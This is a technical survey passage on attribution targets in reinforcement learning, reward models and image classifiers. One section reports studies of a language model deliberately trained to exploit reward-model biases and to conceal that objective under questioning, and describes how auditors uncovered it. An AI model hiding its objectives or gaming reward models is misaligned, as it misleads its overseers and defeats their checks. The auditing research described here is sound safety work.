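*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three targets: what an agent does, what results from it, and what someone predicts will result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car passes road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination, and uses only the direction. At the first junction the sign points right, but the road to the left is equally long. The direction therefore explains why the car turns right, but doesn't affect the length of the journey. An observer can use the distance to predict when the car will arrive, even though it has no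 effect on the car. A value function is also a predictor, so it can depend heavily on something that has no effect on the policy.

The difference grows when the actor and the critic do not share hidden layers. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a set of 16 games with shared or separate networks. They then measured how much information the hidden activations contained about various things. These are the changes when the networks were separate:

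| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the present state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor also gained information about value, apparently because the critic influences which situations the agent seeks out during training. Otherwise, the actor and critic networks specialized in different things.

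Garcin and colleagues illustrate how the policy and value function can depend on different information with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but predicting the reward requires the number of parts left. The most compact representation that is ideal for the critic, which predicts value, would therefore lack the information the actor needs to choose correctly. If the actor and critic are separate networks, an attribution of the value function doesn't even pass through the layers that choose the action.

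### Cues that always appear together

The original CoinRun study had another limitation that a different target would not remove. In every normal level, the coin lies at the end, next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues pointed out that such correlations can distort attributions. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it can add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both splits give the same prediction in every training level, so the reward does not favor either one.

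There are other possibilities. In this table, "coin" and "wall" equal 1 when the object is visible and 0 when it is not, and the shares come from integrated gradients on a normal frame that shows both:

| What the network adds to the value | Coin's share | Wall's share | Coin alone adds | Wall alone adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin + wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3·coin − wall | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2·wall | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
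| 2·coin·wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the shares correctly predict each object's effect on its own. In the last row, the coin and the wall have an effect only when they appear together. The shares are the same as in the first row, but a coin in the middle of the level adds nothing. An attribution on normal frames cannot distinguish these two networks, however accurate it is.

Hilton and colleagues' model may have been closer to the last row than to the first. The background shape it mistook for a coin was next to a wall, and the team that moved the coin also suspected that the model's detection of coins depended on context. The attribution could have correctly shown that the coin raised the value on normal frames, but it would then be a mistake to assume that the coin would do so elsewhere.

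Hilton and colleagues also proposed that a network learns interpretable features only for things that vary enough in training. When they trained on 100 levels, many features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the agents completed only 62–64% of new levels, compared with 99% after training on 100,000. But even the 100,000 levels differed only in layout. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent didn't need to distinguish the coin from the end.

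### What a policy target would have cured

Suppose the target had been the logit for moving right minus the logit for moving left. If the agent moves right by default, this difference is already large at the baseline, so the coin would probably have received little credit, which would have been a useful warning. But a large share for the coin would have proved little. In a normal level the coin and the wall are both to the right, so an agent heading for the coin would make the same moves as one heading for the wall.

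Using the policy as the target would therefore have fixed the error of explaining a prediction instead of a choice, but not the error of looking only at normal levels. Moving the coin while keeping the value function as the target would have fixed only the second error. It would have revealed that the critic depends on the wall, but not that the agent runs straight through it.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows that narrow inputs can also mislead when the target includes the agent's action scores. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. A heat map for one frame strongly highlighted this gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the gap remained, but the highlighting weakened for shifts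 in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. The agent's response depended on where the gap was, so it had not learned to aim at gaps in general. Atrey and colleagues also surveyed research papers and found that only 3 of 46 claims based on such maps came with more direct experimental evidence.

Using a policy target also requires deciding how to treat the other actions. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but a map of the value function highlights it because removing it makes White's position much worse.

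Their method, SARFA, starts from the expected reward Q of each legal move and turns these numbers into relative preferences with softmax. It then removes one piece and combines two measurements:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p} \qquad\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here Δp is the drop in the softmax score of the chosen move, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the preferences among the other moves change. Suppose there are only two moves, with Q-values of 2 and 1, so the chosen move has a score of 73%. Removing the queen lowers both Q-values by 1, so the score stays at 73% and the queen's S is 0. Removing the knight that protects the bishop lowers only the chosen move's Q-value, by 2. The score falls to 27%, and the knight's S is 0.63.

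Puri and colleagues tested the maps with 40 chess players, who each saw 15 puzzles:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Change in the value function or the whole policy | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did better without a map than with one that explained a less specific number. However, the factor K can remove too much when the goal is to understand a choice. In the bishop example, removing a black pawn makes a rival move, to b4, more attractive. SARFA gives the pawn a low score because its effect is on another move, but the pawn may well be part of the reason Stockfish chose b6 rather than b4.

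A simple enough policy can be read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees. In one small grid game, the goal was always in the top right corner, and the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal itself. Tests confirmed this when the agent got stuck after the goal or the lava was moved. A reader could predict this failure from the tree because it specifies the action for every possible input, whereas an attribution explains one input at a time.

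### Cheese, corners and colors

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent often went to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent pursued either goal, depending on the maze. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, and three distances, such as the distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time.

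Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in a middle layer, that were active at the position of the cheese. They tested these channels with activation patching, using the agent's most probable action as the target. Replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed this action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

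Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value also often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track its position too. These experiments avoid both errors in the CoinRun case because they measure the agent's actions in mazes where the cheese and the corner are apart. They show that the policy uses the position of the cheese, even though the agent sometimes ignores it.

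It can be as hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing a color or a shape as whether it is pursuing a coin or a wall. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross and found that shape tended to matter more than color. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held out for testing.

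Some agents learned to pursue one object and then another, and they still preferred features of the first object after the second stage of training. Two agents last rewarded for reaching a red cross can therefore differ in whether they prefer a red ring or a black cross, depending on which object they learned to pursue first.

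## Reward models as targets

A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers train language models to score well on it because helpful answers have no built-in reward like the one in the game CoinRun. A reward model outputs one number for a prompt and a response, which makes it a convenient target for attribution.

### Training on pairs

The usual training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard approach, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

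$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B) $$

Here σ is the sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, this probability is 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

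In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward.

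### An offset that training does not fix

The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt changes both rewards equally:

$$\big(r_A+C(x)\big)-\big(r_B+C(x)\big)=r_A-r_B$$

This is the shift invariance of softmax again, with responses in place of classes. The language model does not depend on the offset either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best possible model under the RLHF objective is

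$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The offset multiplies every response's term by the same factor, and Z(x) cancels it.

An attribution of the raw reward to the words of the prompt can therefore be arbitrary. Suppose the prompt is "Please explain the tides briefly", and a reward model scores a short answer and a long one. Deleting a word from the prompt lowers the rewards by these amounts:

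| Deleted word | Short answer's reward | Long answer's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| briefly | 1 | −2 | 3 |

If the target is the short answer's reward, "Please" seems to matter three times as much as "briefly". But a reward model without the bonus for "Please" would have the same loss and train the same language model. For "briefly", training fixes only the difference of 3 between its two numbers, which shows that the word favors the short answer. Adding 2 to both numbers would make them 3 and 0 and leave that difference unchanged.

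The raw reward is still a usable target if the prompt stays fixed and attribution is limited to the response. The offset is then the same for the baseline and the actual response, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards.

Developers can also remove the offset during training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset. They added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. If the two answers about the tides were the only ones in the data, "Please" would get 0 for both, and "briefly" would get 1.5 and −1.5, which splits the difference evenly around zero. They note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity ratings, don't have this problem.

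Even the differences are well determined only for responses like those in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out pairs from a dataset of helpful conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. An explanation of one model's choice among such responses may not hold for another that fits the preference data equally well.

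### Splitting the reward among layers

A reward is a linear target, the projection of the final activation onto the reward head's vector $w_r$ plus a constant. The library *reward-lens* splits it into one contribution per component, much as ALTI-Logit does with a logit:

$$r=w_r\cdot h_{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell}\big(w_r\cdot\text{attn}_\ell+w_r\cdot\text{mlp}_\ell\big)+b_r$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the embedding, and $\text{attn}_\ell$ and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer ℓ, all taken at the last token. The library treats the final normalization as part of $w_r$, so the split is exact when the normalization factor stays at its actual value. Subtracting each component's contribution for the rejected response from its contribution for the preferred one gives its contribution to the difference in reward.

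The paper applies this to two reward models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, Skywork and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs. In Skywork, the difference between the two responses' projections onto $w_r$ reached half its final value only after about 90% of the layers. In both models, the last MLP's contribution was among the ten largest for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories.

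The paper then compares the contributions with activation patching from the rejected response into the preferred one. These are the rank correlations, ignoring signs, between contribution and patching effect across the 64 components:

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

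On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last three MLPs had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had the largest effect (30.31), followed by the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

According to the paper, later layers can compensate for the loss of a late MLP, while nothing can replace the early layers. Such compensation cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no layer follows it. Ignoring normalization, patching the last MLP should change the reward by the difference between its contributions to the two responses. The effect could be close to zero because the last MLP contributed about as much to the rejected response as to the preferred one, or because the responses had different lengths and the patch did not line up their last tokens.

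The large effects of the early layers are also hard to interpret. The average difference between two helpfulness rewards in Skywork was 6.4, so a change of 30.31 is much larger than is usually needed to turn a preferred response into a rejected one. Patching the first MLP at every token mixes the words of two texts, and the later layers may never have processed anything similar.

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category. The experiment shows that a large contribution does not guarantee a large patching effect, but the means of −0.256 and −0.027 are weak evidence about these models in general.

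### Nineteen rewards in one model

ArmoRM scores each response on 19 objectives, and a separate part of the network weights them according to the prompt, so there is no single vector $w_r$. "The reward" can mean one objective's score, the weighted total or, by default in *reward-lens*, the projection onto the mean of the 19 directions.

The mean direction can rank two responses differently from the model. Suppose there are only two objectives, and response A scores 2 points higher than B on helpfulness but 1 point lower on safety. For a question about cooking, the model weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, so A scores 1.7 points higher overall. For a question about drug doses, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and B scores 0.1 points higher. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 points higher whatever the question, so an attribution along the mean direction would explain a higher score for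 A even when the model scores B higher.

A better target for a single comparison is the weighted total, with the weights fixed at their values for that prompt. This leaves out the prompt's effect on the weights, which would need its own attribution. The library can also return the 19 directions separately. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that separate scores still don't explain why a response scored high on, say, correctness.

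### Explaining a preference by editing the responses

Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward has no clear meaning outside a comparison, so they explain comparisons. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a pair of responses and the reward model's preference between them.
2. For each of 15 preset attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity, have GPT-4o find the relevant words in each response.
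3. Have it rewrite the preferred response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected one to be better, changing little else.
4. Score each rewritten response and check whether it reverses the preference when compared with the other original.

An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that does not is a semifactual. The share of comparisons reversed by editing an attribute measures how sensitive the model is to that attribute.

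In one example, two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both gave the higher score to an answer that declined to look up the owner of a phone number. Making this answer less appropriate, relevant or assertive reversed the first model's preference. The second model's preference reversed only for edits to sensitivity and informativeness, which is closer to what a developer would want from a model that protects privacy. Developers could not have seen this difference from the original rewards.

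Counting reversals, like counting how often a patch changes an answer, ignores the size of the effect. A preset list can also miss important biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases, test them on edited pairs and refine the most promising ones. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a later model than the one in the patching experiment, often gives higher rewards to responses with three spaces between words. On questions about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52. The effect of an edit also depends on the prompt. Formatting an answer as a list made almost no difference on a broad mix of prompts (0.02) but added 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

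He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose reasons for a preference in its own words. They test each reason in both directions. Adding the described behavior to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's. The researchers then train the explainer to favor reasons that pass both tests over reasons that do not. These are the shares of reasons that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with a 4-billion-parameter explainer:

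| Reward model | Preset attributes | Reasons from GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

If each edit raised or lowered the reward at random, 25% of the reasons would pass. The explainer does better, but more than half of its reasons fail. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the preset attributes, because GPT-4o chose three of them for each pair, whereas Jiang and colleagues test all 15.

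One example is the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. Both responses were wrong. The one with the higher reward worked through several steps to reach 24, and the other just stated 4. Removing the steps from the first lowered its reward by 3.59, more than the original gap of 2.42 between the two responses, while adding steps to the second raised its reward by 1.31. RM-Mistral-7B evidently rewards the appearance of a worked solution. The two effects also differ in size, which shows that how much a reason matters depends on the response it is tested in.

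To repair reward models using such reasons, He and colleagues added superficial features to rejected responses and trained the models to keep rejecting them. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the reasons account for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

### Credit for single tokens

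RLHF normally gives the language model its reward only at the end of a response, which does not show how much each token contributed. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward among the tokens with Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is the change in the reward when the token is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the tokens. Computing this exactly would take too many runs of the reward model, so the method masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results, as ContextCite does with sentences. If the method masks only the response's tokens, the offset C(x) goes into the linear model's constant term.

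Koo and colleagues use softmax to turn these credits into positive weights that add up to 1, then multiply each weight by the reward to get the token's share. This discards the signs of the credits and makes the shares depend on the reward's offset again. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the reward is 2, they receive 1.4 and 0.6. If an offset of −4 changes the reward to −2, they receive −1.4 and −0.6, so the token with the higher Shapley value now gets the lower reward. Koo and colleagues argue that spreading the reward over tokens leaves the optimal language model unchanged, but it can still affect how training reaches that model.

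On one dataset, Shapley credit raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 48.7% to 54.0%, but on another it lowered the win rate from 57.6% to 53.8%. Combining it with credits from a similar method and tuning the mixture gave win rates of 56.3% and 64.8% on the two datasets. A better-trained language model is only indirect evidence that the credits are correct, because any way of dividing credit that speeds up learning would also improve the model.

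### What the reward says about the language model

Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best possible model shows how much a reward can explain. Taking the ratio of two responses' probabilities removes Z(x):

$$\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}$$

An attribution of the reward difference explains only the last term. The rest comes from the language model's earlier training. Suppose a reward model adds 0.41 for triple spaces, β is 0.1, and the reference model is a million times more likely to use single spaces. The bonus multiplies the odds of triple spaces by e^4.1, or about 60, so the trained model would use them only about once in 17,000 responses. In practice, it might never learn to use them even that often, because it would rarely produce triple spaces during training and so would rarely receive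 the bonus.

The formula also provides a target that does not require the reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The remaining difference measures how much training changed the language model's preference between them, even if training stopped before reaching the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues' training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits this quantity directly to preference pairs and has no separate reward model to explain.

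A language model also learns to write responses that were not in the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different reward models' scores for a summarizer's outputs agreed less as RLHF went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy became too brief, while those trained for general quality became too wordy. An explanation of such tendencies should therefore attribute rewards on the trained model's responses as well as on the original preference pairs.

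### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a case where the reward explains even less. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

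1. Train the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
2. Use DPO to favor responses that exploit more of these biases, leaving out all examples that involve five of them.
3. Train the model not to reveal its objective under questioning.

The original used supervised training and reinforcement learning in the second stage. In the replication, DPO also made the model exploit the five biases that the DPO training had left out. The reward in the second stage was the number of biases a response exploited, excluding these five. Even a perfect explanation of that reward would not have predicted these behaviors, because the model had learned about the five biases from the documents and generalized from the others.

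Auditors therefore had to examine the language model and its training data. One approach was to take the model out of its role as an assistant, because it had learned to hide its objective mainly in that role. In the original study, asking it to write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods worked until the third stage of training and almost never afterward.

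Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the original audit with AI agents instead of people. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended most on interpretability tools and on searching the training data by meaning. Anthropic had also used this audit to develop the agents, so the rates may be too optimistic.

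Sheshadri and colleagues looked for the objective with a sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn over many prompts and examined the top 20. One feature fired both on the documents describing the biases and where the model exploited a bias, for instance by quoting a country's population or encouraging the user to vote. This suggests that the model represents these otherwise unrelated habits in a common way. In the original Llama model, however, the feature fires mainly on technical and scientific text, so an auditor who did not already know the answer might have overlooked it. The feature's activation also does not show that it causes the behavior.

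These successes with interpretability may depend on how the model learned its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator different tools for auditing 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Tools that use a model's internals helped somewhat on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

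## Testing whether an explanation answers the question asked

An attribution method returns shares for any target the user enters, but those shares may hardly depend on the target. The simplest test is to change the target and see whether the explanation changes. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explained the logits for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and one popular method produced almost identical maps for the two.

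They then compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on each of 200 photographs, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Several methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The same methods also failed a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which the researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The network's predictions change completely, but these methods' maps stay nearly the same.

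### Why some maps ignore the class

One of the methods that failed is a common version of relevance propagation, the method behind conditional attribution, that keeps only positive contributions. If $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, with negative values set to zero, the relevance of unit i is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second. The first unit's share of the relevance then develops as follows:

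| Layers passed | Explaining class A | Explaining class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the two explanations are practically the same. In geometric terms, the columns of a non-negative matrix form a cone, and each further multiplication produces a narrower cone inside it. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the cone shrinks to a single direction c. The product of all the matrices is then $c\gamma^{\top}$ for some vector γ, and for any starting vector v,

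$$(c\gamma^{\top})\,v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$$

The choice of class affects only the number $\gamma^{\top}v$, which scales the whole map and disappears when the software normalizes the colors.

Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this problem because their matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT also passed the tests. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, its maps converged too.

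Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. In a 2018 theoretical analysis, Nie and colleagues concluded that it tends to reconstruct the input instead of explaining the decision. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show which information in the input the network used, not how much each part mattered. If so, they may help locate an object but cannot show which class the object supports.

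Adding a foil does not necessarily fix such a method. In the five-layer example, subtracting one map from another leaves a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. But guided backpropagation's large gain from class competition suggests that small differences can still carry information.

### Overlap between the maps for two classes

*CASE* measures class sensitivity in more recent networks. For each photograph, it explains the two most probable classes, takes the top 5% of pixels from each map, and calculates how many they share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. This is a lenient threshold, since two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 5%. The paper applied the test to its own method, Grad-CAM and four relatives of Grad-CAM, on photographs that the networks had classified correctly:

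| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

DenseNet's good results depend on the layer. All six methods passed when they used its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for most classes. Only Score-CAM and CASE passed when they used the normalization layer just before the classifier, where nearly all channels are active. Class sensitivity therefore depends on the network and layer as well as the method.

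A large overlap is not always a mistake, because the two most probable classes are often similar animals. In the toy classifier, the lynx and cougar logits both depend on fur. To be sure that two maps should differ, one needs an image where the evidence for the two classes is in different places.

### The grid test

The grid-pointing game, which Walter and colleagues used to test class competition, tiles four photographs of different classes into one image. Its score is the fraction of positive attribution that falls in the tile showing the class being explained.

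In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out a weakness of this test. The network processes the whole grid, so a tile can affect the logit of a class shown in another tile. In one of their examples, two opposite tiles show dogs of different species, and features of one dog raise the logit for the other. A correct attribution would credit both tiles, and the test would give it a lower score for doing so.

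They therefore built a stricter version in which the network processes each tile separately and has a separate output for each, so any credit outside the right tile is definitely an error. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class. Gradient-based methods did almost perfectly, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected tile is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because it gives each channel a single weight for the entire image.

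The layer at which a method assigned credit also affected these results. On the ordinary grid, integrated gradients did poorly when it assigned credit to pixels, but did about as well as Grad-CAM when both methods assigned credit to the last spatial layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last part of the network. Blurring the pixel-level map also improved integrated gradients, which outperformed Grad-CAM on VGG11 when the blur was wide enough. The map therefore contained the right information, but spread over noisy pixels.

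Neither version of the grid test shows whether the credit within a tile is correct. A map for "lynx" gets a perfect score if it highlights only the snow in the lynx's tile.

### Deletion and insertion

Researchers commonly test the order of the features with deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked features first and records how quickly the target's value falls. Insertion, which Walter and colleagues also used, restores those features first. Each test produces a curve, and the area under it is a score that researchers can compare with the score for a random order.

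Nguyen gives a rule for applying these tests to any target. The test should change only the features that were eligible for credit, keep fixed whatever the attribution kept fixed, and recompute the number that the attribution explained. If that number was the log-probability of a whole answer, the test has to recompute the original answer's log-probability, because generating a new answer and judging it would test a different explanation.

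The toy classifier shows what happens when someone breaks this rule. For the lynx logit, fur ranks first, followed by tufts and snow, which are tied. For the lynx probability, tufts and snow rank first and fur last. Deleting the inputs in each order gives:

| Inputs deleted | Lynx logit | Lynx probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 73% |
| *Order for the logit* | | |
| Fur | 2 | 88% |
| Fur, tufts | 1 | 73% |
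| *Order for the probability* | | |
| Tufts | 3 | 50% |
| Tufts, snow | 2 | 27% |

Each deletion order is better for its own target. Someone who judged the logit explanation by how much the probability fell would see the probability rise after the first deletion and reject a correct explanation.

A milder mismatch occurs in *CASE*. Its maps explain a class score relative to three frequently confused classes, but the paper evaluates them by how much the predicted class's softmax probability falls when the top 5% of pixels are removed. On VGG, the average fall was 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for Score-CAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM. *CASE* explains that removing evidence shared by several classes can reduce the probability more than removing evidence specific to one. This is plausible, but it means the test does not measure what CASE is meant to find. A better test would measure the gap between the predicted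 class and those three classes.

Deletion may also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with gray patches or a sentence with missing words, so the target may fall partly because the input is unfamiliar. Sarpong and Commey list this problem among the common failures of occlusion.

### Good rankings without completeness

Nguyen's experiments on OLMoE suggest that checking completeness, which requires only adding up the shares, is a poor substitute for insertion and deletion tests. Completeness failed there, but the rankings still beat random orders on 78% of the target tokens under insertion and, as mentioned earlier, 91% under deletion. The tests changed 12 token positions and compared each ranking with five random orders.

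Larger completeness errors were only weakly associated with worse rankings. The rank correlation between the size of the error and the ranking's advantage over random orders was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. This makes sense because completeness depends on the sum of the shares, while deletion depends on their order. Doubling every share breaks completeness without changing the order. An explanation can also satisfy completeness and still rank tokens badly, for example if the shares of the most and least important tokens are swapped.

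The completeness error also depends on how the model generates text. Nguyen repeated the measurement on Steerling, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several stages instead of generating them from left to right. The error fell from 97% with one integration step to 18% with 256 steps. On OLMoE, it stayed high and unstable unless the selection of sub-networks was frozen.

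But a random order is a weak baseline, since any method that gives little credit to punctuation might outperform it. It is also unclear whether the tests followed Nguyen's own rule. The attributions explain each token's logit, but the framework lists the log-probability as the score for this setting, and the paper doesn't specify which of the two the tests recomputed.

### The impossibility theorem

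Even a correct division of the target among the input features may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to know how a small change in one feature affects a model's output. For example, someone denied a loan may ask whether saving more would help.

Suppose the applicant has savings of 10,000 dollars, the baseline is 0, and savings are the only input. Completeness then fixes the share of savings as the score at 10,000 minus the score at 0. Three models can give these scores:

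| Model | Score at $0 | Score at $10,000 | Score at $11,000 | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.2 | −3 |

Savings has the same share in models A and B, but saving more helps under A and hurts under B. Models A and C respond identically to extra savings, but their shares for savings have opposite signs. The share depends on the score at the baseline, which does not affect what happens near 10,000 dollars.

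The theorem generalizes this example to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
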